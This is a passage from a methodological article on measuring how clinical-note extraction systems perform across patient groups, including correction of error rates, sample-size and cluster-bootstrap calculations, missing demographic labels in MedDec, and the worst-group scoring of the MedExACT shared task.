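Experts can annotate the notes of a sample of patients from each group to estimate the error rates. A simple random sample may contain few patients with a rare condition. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives the example of a disease with 2% prevalence, for which a sample of 500 patients would include only about 10 cases. The paper suggests including a larger share of the patients whom the system flagged.

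The analysis then has to account for the uneven sampling. If experts checked 250 flagged and 250 unflagged patients from a group B of 10,000, they would find about 224 true cases among the flagged patients and 18 among the unflagged, so recall would appear to be 93%. But each unflagged patient in the sample represents about 34 patients in the group, and each flagged patient represents about 6. Weighting the counts by these numbers gives the correct recall of 70%.

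Correction also shows how uncertain the comparison is. With 10,000 patients per group, the uncorrected data would show a gap of 4 points with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 5, which looks convincing but is wrong. If experts checked a random 500 patients per group, the corrected gap would be zero, with an interval of about −4 to 4. In a more extreme example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correction reduced the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because specificity was estimated from only 32 women.

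Prediction-powered inference, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the annotated sample with the system's output in a different way. For a share or an average, the estimate is

average system answer for all patients − average of (system answer − expert answer) in the annotated sample.

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the second part the rectifier. In group B, the system flags 15.6% of the 10,000 patients. If it flags 78 of the 500 annotated patients and the experts find 100 true cases among those 500, the rectifier is (78 − 100)/500, or −4.4 percentage points. Subtracting the rectifier from 15.6% gives an estimate of 20%. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 points either way, compared with 3.5 points using the experts' answers alone and 3.3 points using the misclassification formula.

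Prediction-powered inference makes no assumptions about how the system works, but in its basic form it requires the annotated patients to be a random sample of the group under study. The misclassification formula can use a sample with a different prevalence, provided that recall and specificity are the same as in the study group. Prediction-powered inference can also give wider intervals than the annotated sample alone if the system's output is poor. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving predictions less weight when they are inaccurate.

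Researchers without an annotated sample can still test a range of plausible error rates. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* describes a formal version of this, called quantitative bias analysis. If recall in group B could be between 60% and 90%, the true share of its patients with food insecurity could be between 15.5% and 23.4%. Researchers then can't tell whether that share is higher or lower than group A's 20%.

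If experts annotate only the notes, all these corrections estimate the share of patients with a documented problem, not the share who have the problem.

### Extracted facts as risk factors

Researchers also use extracted facts to explain outcomes, for example to ask whether patients who live alone die sooner. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) examines this use in Cox regression, the standard method for analyzing the time until an event such as death. Companies that sell extracted data often report its accuracy without sharing the annotated sample, so their customers can't calculate a correction themselves.

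Sondhi shows that recall, precision and F1 aren't enough for the correction. Two systems can match on all three and still bias the results differently, because errors in one variable may be related to the true values of another. If one system misses "lives alone" at random and another misses it mainly for older patients, they could have the same recall but affect an age-adjusted analysis differently.

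Sondhi's correction uses a calibration slope, which measures how much the true value changes when the extracted value changes. For a single yes-or-no fact, it is the share of flagged patients who have the fact minus the share of unflagged patients who have it. In the example with equal need, the slope is 0.89 for group A and 0.83 for group B. Extraction errors multiply the estimated effect (the logarithm of the hazard ratio) by roughly the slope. If living alone raised the death rate by 82% in both groups, separate analyses would show an increase of about 71% in group A and 64% in group B. Dividing each estimated effect by its group's slope would remove the false difference between the groups.

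With several variables, the slope becomes a matrix. Sondhi recommends that data vendors publish this matrix along with figures on its uncertainty. Researchers who analyze patient groups separately would need both for each group. The correction works best when extraction is already accurate. It also assumes that errors are unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same true values. This assumption may fail if patients close to death have more notes, because more notes give the system more chances to find each fact.

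### When unequal scores are not unfair

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, object to treating equal scores as the test of fairness. They argue that when groups differ in health or living conditions, even the best possible model will usually score differently for each group. Unequal scores therefore don't prove that a model is unfair, nor do equal scores prove that it is fair, particularly if the test data misrepresent the patients it will serve.

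They distinguish several ways groups can differ, two of which are especially relevant to notes. In label shift, a condition is more common in one group, but patients who have it look the same in the data whichever group they belong to. The housing example is a case of label shift. A model that doesn't use group membership will then have the same recall and false-positive rate in both groups. In presentation shift, the condition is equally common in both groups but appears differently in the data, as when clinicians describe the same problem in different words. Recall can then differ, and adjusting for prevalence won't explain the gap. Real notes probably involve both kinds of shift.

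The objection is strongest when researchers use notes to infer patients' actual circumstances, because if clinicians write less about one group, even a perfect reader will miss more about it. It is weaker when the reference standard is what the note states, because a perfect reader would then score 100% in every group. A gap between groups on such a test means the system is making avoidable errors, though harder notes may explain why it makes more of them in one group.

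Pfohl and colleagues recommend publishing a controlled comparison alongside each group's ordinary score. Researchers choose a factor that might explain the gap, such as disease, reweight the results for all patients to match one group's mix, and compare the reweighted score with that group's actual score. In the earlier example of a system that finds facts about heart disease more often than substance abuse, the reweighted recall for group B is 62%. If group B's actual recall is also 62%, disease mix explains why it differs from the overall figure. If it is 57%, disease mix leaves 5 points unexplained.

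The choice of factor depends on what researchers believe caused the difference, so Pfohl and colleagues also want them to state those assumptions. Their simulations largely matched the theory. In US census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted income than when they predicted public insurance coverage. Pfohl and colleagues did not test the method on clinical notes.

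A gap between groups can still be a problem even when disease explains it. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a controlled comparison can't always distinguish a poor model from unavoidable differences between groups. The system in the example might do badly on substance abuse because its developers had few notes on it for training. Controlling for disease would then hide a weakness that the developers might be able to fix.

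Neither kind of comparison is reliable if selection for the test is related to group and health, unless researchers know how patients were selected. For example, reweighting the Florida survey's results by disease or age would not show how the system performs for the patients the comparison left out.

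## How many patients are needed, and how to know who belongs to which group

Evaluating each group separately requires enough patients in each one and a reliable record of who belongs to it. Most public collections of clinical notes are too small to detect a gap of a few percentage points between groups, and many records don't include the patient's race or language.

### How many facts and notes a comparison needs

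Researchers who plan a comparison usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist. They also choose the power, the chance of detecting a real gap of a given size, which is usually 80%. To tell a recall of p₁ from a recall of p₂, each group then needs this many facts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. For recalls of 0.90 and 0.85,

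n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680.

Smaller gaps need far more data. Telling 0.90 from 0.875 takes about 2,500 facts per group.

The formula assumes that the facts are independent, but facts from the same note rarely are, since a system that misses an abbreviation once will usually miss it again. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike the results are within a note than between notes. With m facts per note, the required number of facts grows by a factor called the design effect:

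design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 facts per note and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group then needs nearly 2,000 facts, or about 99 notes.

A correlation of 0.1 is plausible for real notes. Elgaar and Amiri's tagger found 54.5% of the 1,954 drug decisions in 53 discharge summaries. Their 95% confidence interval, which allows for clustering, runs from 48.6% to 59.7%. If the decisions were independent, it would run only from 52.3% to 56.7%. The wider interval implies a design effect of about 6 and a correlation of about 0.15. The same calculation gives a correlation of only about 0.03 for diagnoses and other judgments about the patient's problems, so researchers should estimate the correlation for their own task.

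Annotating more facts in the same notes soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.1, a note never gives more information than 10 independent facts would, however many it contains. In MedDec, the average summary about a patient recorded as not proficient in English has 140 decisions, which give about as much information as nine independent ones. MedDec's test set has 48 summaries. If its mix matched the whole dataset, about five would be about such patients and 28 about English-proficient patients. For a system with a recall of around 50%, comparing those two groups would have 80% power only for gaps of 22 percentage points or more.

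The size of the smaller group limits the comparison. Even with unlimited notes from group A, researchers would need about 58 notes from group B to distinguish a recall of 0.85 from one of 0.90. With ten notes per group, they would miss that gap about six times out of seven. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore means little without a confidence interval showing which gaps can be ruled out.

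### The cluster bootstrap

Researchers don't have to estimate the correlation to get a confidence interval that allows for it. The cluster bootstrap does this by redrawing whole notes at random:

1. List the notes in each group. If some patients have several notes, list patients instead.
2. From each list, draw as many notes as it contains, putting each one back before the next draw. Some notes will come up more than once and others not at all.
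3. Collect all the facts from the drawn notes. If a note came up twice, count its facts twice.
4. Calculate recall for each group, then the gap between them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times.
6. Sort the gaps and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% confidence interval.

Resampling individual facts would separate errors that occur together and make the confidence interval too narrow. Elgaar and Amiri resampled whole summaries. Resampling patients would be slightly safer because some patients in MedDec have more than one summary (451 summaries come from 419 patients, according to Elgaar and colleagues).

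The bootstrap is unreliable when there are few notes or the results don't vary. Elgaar and Amiri's tagger found none of the 41 decisions about gathering information and none of the five decisions to defer a judgment. The bootstrap gave an interval of 0% to 0% for both categories, because every redraw contained only misses. Even if the decisions are treated as independent, an exact calculation shows that true recall could be as high as 9% for the larger category and 52% for the smaller one.

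### An example of candid reporting

The question-answering test *ClinicalBench* shows how to publish results that are too imprecise to support a conclusion. It has 400 questions about 43 patients. The table gives the accuracy of its full system by patient group:

| Group | Patients | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 249 | 69.9% |
| Men | 17 | 151 | 67.5% |
| Under 65 | 28 | 258 | 69.4% |
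| 65 and over | 15 | 142 | 68.3% |
| White | 33 | 290 | 71.7% |
| Non-White | 10 | 110 | 61.8% |

The 10-point gap by race could be due to chance. If answers about the same patient have a correlation of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points in favor of non-White patients to about 24 points in favor of White patients. Detecting a gap between 70% and 60% with 80% power would take nearly 70 patients per group, each with ten questions.

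The paper calls these comparisons underpowered and acknowledges that a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a meaningful difference. It also acknowledges that 43 patients are few for a cluster bootstrap, which works better with at least 50. The table lists patients as well as questions, so readers can make the rough calculation above themselves, but confidence intervals for each group would have made it unnecessary. The text gives the largest group as 26 patients, but the table lists 33 White patients.

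Including more patients would not fix the errors that defective reference answers cause in these scores. A physician's audit found defects in 56% of the reference answers it covered, and nobody has published the defect rate by patient group.

### Why the worst of many groups looks worse than it is

Developers who test many groups often report the largest gap or the lowest score. Both exaggerate the disparity when groups are small, because the group with the lowest score usually scored low partly by chance.

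Suppose that a system has a recall of exactly 85% in each of nine separate groups, with 20 facts per note and a correlation of 0.1. The table shows what researchers would find on average:

| Notes per group | Lowest group's recall | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.6% | 12.8 points |
| 25 | 81.0% | 8.1 points |
| 100 | 83.0% | 4.0 points |
| 400 | 84.0% | 2.0 points |

All of these gaps are due to chance. With ten notes per group, a system that performs equally well for every group would typically show a gap of nearly 13 points. This exaggeration also distorts comparisons between characteristics, because a split into nine language groups will tend to show a larger gap than a split into two sexes, even when the system performs equally well for everyone.

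Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed mathematically and in simulations that many common measures of disparity have this problem. They propose estimating the variance between groups and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce:

true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

With ten notes per group, the standard error of each group's recall is about 4.3 points, so chance alone produces a variance of about 18.5 between groups. If the observed variance is also about 18.5, subtracting the chance variance leaves an estimated true variance close to zero. This subtraction corrects the overall measure of disparity, but it doesn't identify which group, if any, has a real problem.

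Testing every pair of groups can also produce false alarms. Nine groups form 36 pairs, so at the 5% level a system that is equally accurate for every group would show nearly two significant gaps on average. A Bonferroni correction prevents most of these false alarms but roughly doubles the number of facts needed per group. Researchers can avoid much of this increase by choosing a few comparisons before they see the results.

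### Getting more from small groups

Oversampling is the simplest way to improve a comparison with a small group. If group B accounts for 10% of a hospital's notes, a simple random sample would need about 630 notes to distinguish a recall of 0.90 in group A from 0.85 in group B. Drawing equal numbers from each group reduces that to about 200 notes in total. The notes still have to be a random sample within each group, and the overall score needs weights that restore the hospital's mix of patients. Oversampling can't help when a hospital has only 30 notes for a group.

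A logistic regression on sex, race, language and the kind of fact uses data from all the groups together, so the estimate for sex is based on patients of every race, including those in groups too small to analyze separately. Researchers who use this model assume that sex has the same effect in each racial group unless they add a term that lets the effect vary.

Shrinkage moves each group's score toward the overall score, with the largest moves for the least certain scores:

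adjusted score = overall score + w × (group's score − overall score)

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + squared standard error)

Suppose overall recall is 85%, the true differences between groups have a standard deviation of 3 points, and one group has a measured recall of 76%. With ten notes from that group, w is about 0.33 and the adjusted recall is 82%; with 100 notes, w is about 0.83 and the adjusted recall is 77.5%.

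Shrinkage reduces the average error in the estimated scores across groups, but it assumes that a small group probably resembles the others. A system that fails for one small group will look better for that group than it is, so researchers should also publish the unadjusted scores and their intervals.

This trade-off is more severe for intersectional groups, such as Black women who don't speak English well. MedExACT, the shared task built on MedDec, scores two sexes, five racial groups and two language groups separately. Combining these categories would divide the 48 test summaries among 20 groups, many of which would be empty.

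An additive regression can still predict recall for a combination with hardly any notes. If recall is 90% for English-speaking men, 85% for English-speaking women and 85% for men who speak another language, the model predicts 78% for women who speak another language. The prediction assumes that the two disadvantages add up on the log-odds scale. That assumption could fail if, for example, clinicians often rely on husbands to interpret for these women, because the women's notes could then have problems not found in the notes of English-speaking women or of men who speak another language.

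A multilevel model relaxes this assumption by giving each combination its own deviation from the additive prediction:

log-odds of finding a fact = baseline + sex + race + language + deviation for the combination

The model shrinks each deviation toward zero unless the data support it. With 100 notes about women who speak another language, a true recall of 65% would pull the estimate well below 78%. With three notes, the estimate would stay near 78% and could hide the low recall. These models are useful for deciding which combinations need more annotation, but they can't show that a combination with almost no data is safe. They also need a separate term for each note, or clustering within notes will make the results look too certain.

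### Who records a patient's group

All these methods assume that the group labels are correct. Registration staff usually enter a patient's sex, race and language, and the information may come from the patient, a relative or the clerk's own impression. Most datasets don't record which source was used. MedDec takes its race and language labels from MIMIC's admissions table and its sex labels from the patients table.

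A label can also measure something other than what researchers want to study. The US government's definition of limited English proficiency covers a person's primary language and their ability to read, write, speak or understand English, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). A hospital's language field covers only part of this definition. A patient who prefers Spanish may speak excellent English, and the field doesn't show whether an interpreter was present. Xue and colleagues found that recorded sex has a similar limitation for gender-expansive patients.

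Missing labels can be more common than recorded ones. Mass General Brigham Health Plan's *MGBHP Medicaid Member Language Needs and Language Services Report* lists the language as "not specified" for 62% of 145,284 members and only as "other" for another 2%. Among members with a named language, 70% speak a language other than English. The share among all members could be anywhere from 25%, if all the remaining members speak English, to 89%, if none do. Spanish speakers outnumber English speakers among members with a named language, so the plan may be more likely to record a language when a member needs help with English. If so, leaving out members with no recorded language would greatly overstate the non-English share.

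Patients with missing labels may also differ in health. *Preferred Language and Inpatient Mortality*, a poster on patients admitted to medical wards in New York's Mount Sinai health system in 2022, reports higher mortality among patients with no recorded language than among those with one. The system's codes for a missing language include "need to collect" and "unable to communicate", and the second could describe a patient too ill to answer. A study that excludes these patients may leave out some of the sickest people in the hospital, whose notes could be among the hardest to extract information from.

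### Estimating race from names and addresses

When race is missing, researchers sometimes estimate it from the patient's surname and address, as Hulchafo and colleagues did for the birth notes. The usual method combines two sets of population figures:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

If 40% of people with a patient's surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in the patient's neighborhood, then the odds that the patient is Black are (0.4 / 0.6) × 3 = 2, or a probability of 67%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group.

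Wrong labels usually shrink a measured gap. Suppose that a system's recall is 90% for White patients and 80% for Black patients. Among patients the method labels Black, 80% are Black, and among those it labels White, 5% are Black. Measured recall is then

- Labeled Black: 0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 90% = 82%
- Labeled White: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 80% = 89.5%

The true gap of 10 points appears as 7.5. The calculation assumes that mislabeled patients are typical of their actual group, which may be false because the labels depend partly on where people live. If Black patients in segregated neighborhoods use hospitals whose notes are harder to read, the method will most reliably identify the Black patients for whom recall is lowest. For example, recall might be 75% for the 60% of Black patients who live in such neighborhoods and 87.5% for the rest, an average of 80%. If the method labels only the first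 group as Black, the gap will appear to be nearly 15 points instead of 10.

Estimated labels can therefore hide or exaggerate a gap. Asking a random sample of patients for their race would show how often the labels are wrong and let researchers check whether recall differs between correctly and incorrectly labeled patients of the same race.

### Missing languages in MedDec

MedDec appears to show how a blank field can become a group label. In the 2024 paper, Elgaar and colleagues counted 260 summaries for patients proficient in English, 45 for patients who were not, and 146, almost a third of the 451, with no recorded language. The dataset's download page describes 85.2% of the patients as proficient in English, but that percentage covers only the 305 summaries with a recorded language, and the share of all summaries is 58%.

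Two papers from 2026 divide every decision between English and non-English patients. One is Elgaar and Amiri's study of wording. The other is Elgaar, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Medical Decision Extraction, Analysis, and Classification Task (MedExACT)*, which describes the shared task. The table compares the numbers of decisions:

| Data | English | Non-English | No recorded language |
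|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset, 2024 paper | 37,026 | 6,295 | 13,968 |
| Full dataset, Elgaar and Amiri | 35,662 | 19,719 | 0 |
| MedExACT test set | 4,134 | 1,944 | 0 |

The figure of 13,968 is the total for men and women minus the number of decisions with a recorded language. The same subtraction gives the zeros for both later papers, because their English and non-English counts add up to their counts for men and women.

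The non-English count more than tripled between the 2024 paper and Elgaar and Amiri's study, although the total number of decisions fell by about 3%. The 2024 counts for non-English patients and patients with no recorded language add up to 20,263, close to the later figure of 19,719. The later studies most likely counted every patient not recorded as an English speaker as non-English, including those with no recorded language.

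The recoding remains an inference because the public documentation doesn't confirm it. In the instructions for the code, Elgaar and colleagues tell users to build the group labels from MIMIC's tables with a script, but they give no rule for blank language fields. The official evaluation script then scores only "English" and "Non-English". An older version of the code, published by the Computational Language Understanding Lab (2024), reads the language from a finished file, so it doesn't show how the labels were created. Anyone with access to MIMIC could check the recoding by comparing the blank language fields for the 451 summaries with the labeling script's output.

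If the inference is correct, only about 31% of the decisions in the later non-English group come from patients with a recorded language other than English. Some patients with blank fields probably speak another language too. If they do so as often as patients with a recorded language, about 41% of the group's decisions come from patients who speak a language other than English. A real 10-point gap in recall between English speakers and others would then appear as roughly 3 to 4 points, provided that recall is the same for English speakers with and without blank fields.

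However, recoding could also create a gap. If patients with blank fields were sicker, which is possible given the Mount Sinai results, a system could do worse on their notes for reasons unrelated to language. The five best MedExACT systems scored 0.7 to 2.0 points lower on the non-English group than the English group. Those differences could understate a real language gap or come entirely from patients with no recorded language. The same ambiguity affects Elgaar and Amiri's comparison of wording, but not the earlier comparison by Amiri and colleagues, because it used the original groups of 260 and 45.

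The race labels in the shared task may have a similar problem. Twenty MedDec summaries have no recorded race, yet MedExACT's five racial groups cover all the test decisions. "Other" accounts for 14% of those decisions, compared with 5% in the full dataset. Missing race may have been recoded as "Other", but the difference could also be chance in a set of 48 summaries.

Treating "not recorded" as a separate group would avoid the ambiguity. Researchers could then compare the groups with known labels and report how much the gap would change if all the unlabeled patients belonged to one group or the other.

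### Privacy and the meaning of race categories

Hospitals have good reason to be careful with group labels, because linking race, language or gender identity to medical notes makes patients easier to identify and a data leak more harmful. MedDec reduces the risk by distributing its annotations without the notes or the demographic data. Users must complete training and sign an agreement to get both from MIMIC.

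Published tables can also reveal information about individuals. One racial group in MedDec contains a single summary, so its column describes the decisions made about one person. Those percentages are harmless, but a similar table of drug use or HIV status might not be. Masking small counts would prevent this. California's health data agency, HCAI, masks every count from 1 to 29 in *Preferred Languages Spoken in California Healthcare Facilities*.

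A similar rule for extraction tests would lose little statistical information, because a group with fewer than 30 notes is too small for a precise comparison anyway. But it would leave small groups out of the published results. Hospitals could instead run the same test internally and share only the numbers of facts found and missed in each group, with a measure of their uncertainty. Combining these results could make a group large enough to report without any notes leaving the hospital. HCAI also excludes unknown languages from its data, which extraction studies shouldn't copy because it hides how many labels are missing.

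Another objection is to grouping patients by race, because racial categories are social classifications that differ between countries and change over time. A category such as "Asian" also combines people with very different languages and histories. Publishing error rates by race could encourage readers to treat race as a biological cause of the errors. Some critics would prefer to measure the likely causes directly, such as the hospital, the author of the note, the patient's illnesses and the use of an interpreter.

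Measuring possible causes directly is better for finding out how to fix a gap. If errors are concentrated at one hospital, a developer can add that hospital's notes to the training data, but knowing that errors are more common for Black patients doesn't show what in the text to correct. However, researchers can measure only the causes they have thought of, and fields such as interpreter use are often missing. A comparison by race can reveal a problem that nobody anticipated. It also tests whether a system makes more errors about people who already face unequal treatment because of how others classify them, a question that doesn't depend on biology.

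Race is a social category, which affects how researchers should collect and report it. Self-reported race is usually the best choice for studying which patients the errors affect, while a clerk's or clinician's impression may be more relevant to how staff treat and write about a patient. Papers should state which one they use. More detailed categories would describe patients better but make the groups smaller. If each group needs about 100 notes, splitting "Asian" into six national origins would require 600 notes instead of 100 to compare each origin with another group at the same precision.

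## Ranking systems by their worst group and reducing gaps

Developers usually compare a system's performance across patient groups only after they finish building it, if at all. MedExACT, the 2026 shared task built on MedDec, made this comparison part of the competition. Teams trained extraction systems on 350 discharge summaries, checked them on another 53, and submitted answers for 48 more whose reference standard the organizers kept hidden. Half of each system's final score came from its overall performance, and half from its performance on the patient group where it scored lowest.

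### How the score works

For each decision, a system had to return the start and end of the span and one of nine categories. Elgaar and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Span F1 uses exact matching, apart from trivial differences such as punctuation at the edges, and the category must also be right. Token F1 scores the category of each word or punctuation mark, so a system that finds most of a long span still gets credit. The evaluation script then combines them:

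Base = (span F1 + token F1) / 2

Final = (Base + lowest Base among the nine groups) / 2

The nine groups are two sexes, five racial groups and two language groups, so every patient belongs to three of them. The winning team, CUAMC, had a span F1 of 0.542 and a token F1 of 0.667, which gives a Base of 0.604. Its lowest group scored 0.589, so its final score was

(0.604 + 0.589) / 2 ≈ 0.596.

A team gains 1 point if it raises its lowest group's score by 2 points without changing its Base. It also gains 1 point if it raises its Base by 2 points without changing the lowest group's score, even though this widens the gap. The formula therefore rewards improvement in the lowest group but doesn't penalize the gap itself.

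### What the systems scored

The leaderboard lists 37 runs, with a median final score of 0.533. The organizers' own baseline scored 0.511 and came 28th. The table gives the Base score in each group for the baseline and the top four teams. The third column divides each group's spans by 127, the average number per summary, to show roughly how many summaries the group contains:

| Group | Spans | Summaries (estimate) | Baseline | CUAMC | LAMAR | Otter | ELiRF-UPV |
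|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,298 | 18 | 0.559 | 0.628 | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.615 |
| Men | 3,780 | 30 | 0.512 | 0.589 | 0.590 | 0.576 | 0.572 |
| White | 4,673 | 37 | 0.528 | 0.599 | 0.597 | 0.586 | 0.578 |
| African American | 313 | 2.5 | 0.492 | 0.590 | 0.594 | 0.570 | 0.597 |
| Hispanic | 89 | 0.7 | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.628 | 0.701 | 0.613 |
| Asian | 148 | 1.2 | 0.572 | 0.589 | 0.621 | 0.585 | 0.586 |
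| Other | 855 | 7 | 0.530 | 0.636 | 0.609 | 0.617 | 0.638 |
| English | 4,134 | 33 | 0.539 | 0.610 | 0.608 | 0.599 | 0.591 |
| Non-English | 1,944 | 15 | 0.515 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.582 | 0.584 |

In the top four systems, the lowest group scored 0.012 to 0.023 below Base, compared with 0.038 below for the baseline. CUAMC's gap is smaller than the baseline's because the low-scoring groups improved. It beat the baseline in every group except Hispanic patients, where the two were nearly equal, and scored almost 10 points higher for African American patients, the baseline's lowest group.

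Scores were lower for the non-English group than for the English group in 28 runs, equal in five and higher in four. The differences were mostly small, and the non-English group probably includes many patients with no recorded language. The team CanSA had one of the larger differences, at 4.3 points. Alliheedi, Mercer and colleagues' *Zero-Shot, Fine-Tuned, and Retrieval-Augmented Extraction of Clinical Decisions with Corpus Boundary Diagnostics* (2026) describes the team's work, which included both prompting language models and training them further. The team's best submission ranked 34th.

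The most consistent result was that systems scored higher on notes about women than on notes about men. This happened in 36 of the 37 runs, and the gap was 2.7 to 6.0 points among the top five. The only exception was a run that got almost nothing right, with a Base of 0.047.

### Why the result for women is surprising

Based on writing style, we would expect the opposite, because text about women in MedDec is more narrative and Elgaar and Amiri's tagger missed more narrative spans.

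The agreement among runs can't establish that notes about women are easier in general, because all 37 systems read the same 48 summaries. If a few of the roughly 18 summaries about women happened to be easy, nearly every system would score higher on women. If Base varies from summary to summary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average Base between 18 summaries and 30 would extend about 6 points either way, which is as large as the biggest difference in the top five.

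The result doesn't refute the effect of wording either, because differences in disease could easily outweigh it. F1 also depends on precision, while Elgaar and Amiri measured only recall, and they measured it on the 53 validation summaries, which could differ in style from the hidden ones. The organizers could learn more by calculating the same style measures for the 48 hidden summaries and comparing men and women with the same disease.

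For a hospital, the practical lesson is that a plausible argument about writing style can get even the direction of a gap wrong.

### A ranking that can depend on one patient

The hidden set has 89 spans about Hispanic patients, fewer than the average summary contains, so the Hispanic score probably comes from one patient. The Asian score probably comes from one or two patients, and the African American score from two or three. Small groups can produce extreme scores by chance, and the formula picks out the lowest score.

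African American patients alone had the lowest score in 16 of the 37 runs, Asian patients in four and Hispanic patients in one. In those 21 runs, half of the final score probably came from at most three patients.

Some of this noise cancels out when ranking systems, because a note that is hard for one system tends to be hard for the others. But the systems don't all do poorly on the same notes. Among the top four, scores on Hispanic patients ranged from 0.613 to 0.701. ELiRF-UPV scored higher on African American patients than on White patients, while the other three scored lower. Judging racial fairness from a different one of these systems could therefore reverse the conclusion, even with the same two or three patients.

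The top four would have finished in the same places on Base alone, but the worst-group half of the formula mattered more further down the ranking. A run called rm-rf-humans had the 18th-highest Base but finished 29th because its score for Asian patients was 0.476. Without that group, its final score would have been about 0.528 instead of 0.510, and it would have placed roughly 22nd.

The run suxinqi finished two places above the baseline even though it scored lower in eight of the nine groups. It ranked higher because it scored 0.567 on African American patients, where the baseline scored 0.492. If those few patients are typical, the formula worked as its designers intended, by rewarding a system that helps the group the baseline handles worst, but if they aren't, it rewarded a system that is worse for almost everybody.

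### The case for ranking on the worst group

Elgaar and colleagues argue that shared tasks should include group performance in the main ranking rather than check it afterward. Their best argument is that teams work on whatever the leaderboard measures. Many participants treated the final score as their main target during development. The competition also produced nine group scores for each of 37 runs, far more than developers of extraction systems normally publish.

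There is less support for Elgaar and colleagues' claim that the small gaps among the top four teams indicate deliberate tuning. They credit CUAMC, Otter and fifth-placed MedMBZ with methods aimed at the lowest group, and these teams' lowest groups scored 1.6, 2.3 and 2.5 points below Base. The other two teams in the top five, LAMAR and ELiRF-UPV, had gaps of 1.2 and 1.7 points.

The LAMAR team published its method and code in biodatlab's *Agreement-Driven LLM Ensembles for Clinical Decision Extraction from Discharge Summaries*, which describes no training step that uses patients' sex, race or language. The team trained three versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a fairly small language model, to copy out each summary with tags around the decisions. The first version learned only from the original training notes, the second had additional reinforcement learning, and the third also learned from selected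 unannotated summaries that the first had labeled. The team then grouped overlapping spans from the three versions, scored each group of spans by how well the versions agreed, and set the boundaries by weighted vote. According to biodatlab, combining the versions improved every metric.

A system can therefore have a small gap simply because it is accurate and stable. But the smaller groups have so few patients that the order of these five gaps could also be due to chance.

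Publishing scores by group and giving teams a reason to improve them both seem worthwhile, but letting a single patient decide half of a score does not. The organizers could take the minimum only over groups above a certain size and publish the other groups' scores beside their patient counts, though teams would then have no competitive reason to improve their systems for the smallest groups. Annotating more notes would be better. Moving notes from the rest of MedDec into the test set wouldn't be enough, because the whole dataset has only 25 summaries about Hispanic patients and 15 about Asian patients.

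### Changing how a system trains

To raise their lowest group score, teams used methods such as oversampling, group-aware training losses, adversarial training and choosing among saved versions of a model. The overview doesn't compare any system with and without one of these methods, so the leaderboard can't show how much each contributed.

Oversampling repeats the notes of smaller groups during training so that they have more influence. If MedDec's training notes have the same mix of patients as the whole dataset, roughly 254 are for White patients and 12 for Asian patients. To give the two groups equal influence, a team would have to show the model each Asian patient's note about 21 times as often as each White patient's. The model may then memorize those few notes without learning anything that helps with other Asian patients. Oversampling is more promising when a group has a few hundred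 varied notes but makes up a small share of the total.

A worst-group training loss adjusts the influence of each group as training proceeds. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are, and ordinary training minimizes its average over all notes. Worst-group training minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest, usually by updating a weight for each group:

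new weight ∝ old weight × e^(η × group's loss)

η controls how fast the weights change. If two groups with equal weights have losses of 0.4 and 0.7, and η is 1, one update changes the weights to 43% and 57%. If the losses stayed the same, the second group would have 95% of the weight after ten updates. In practice, its loss should fall as its weight grows. However, a group's loss can also be high because its annotations are inconsistent, and then the method gives more weight to labels that nobody could predict. The method can also fail for very small groups. Once the model has memorized their few training notes, their loss is close to zero and their weight shrinks, even if the model still does badly on new notes.

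*MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of methods for reducing bias in medical image classifiers, found that the best of them did not significantly outperform ordinary training, whether the test data resembled the training data or came from elsewhere. Results for text could differ, but a training loss designed to reduce bias may not help there either.

Adversarial training tries to make a model ignore the patient's group. A second model attempts to predict the group from the first model's internal representation of the text, and the first model learns to do its task while making that prediction fail. But a patient's group and illness are related, so a model that can't represent anything associated with being Black may also lose information about sickle cell disease. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025) report in *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating* that methods of this general kind often reduce accuracy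 in diagnosing skin disease, because they remove useful clinical clues along with the group information. They instead propose a model with specialized components for different groups.

Checkpoint selection is the simplest of these methods. Developers save a copy of the model at intervals during training and normally keep the one with the best average. Suppose one copy has a recall of 90% for group A and 70% for group B, and a later copy has 88% and 76%. If group A supplies 80% of the facts, the first copy has the higher average, at 86% against 85.6%. A developer who selects by the lowest group's recall would keep the second copy, losing 0.4 points of average recall but gaining 6 points in group B. *MEDFAIR* found that the rule for selecting a model can greatly affect worst-group performance, and recommends comparing methods only when they use the same rule.

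Selecting a checkpoint reliably requires enough validation patients in each group. With MedDec's demographic mix, the 53 validation summaries would cover about five African American patients, three Hispanic patients and two Asian patients. A team that compares many checkpoints on so few patients will tend to pick one that scored well on them by chance.

### Changing the cutoffs

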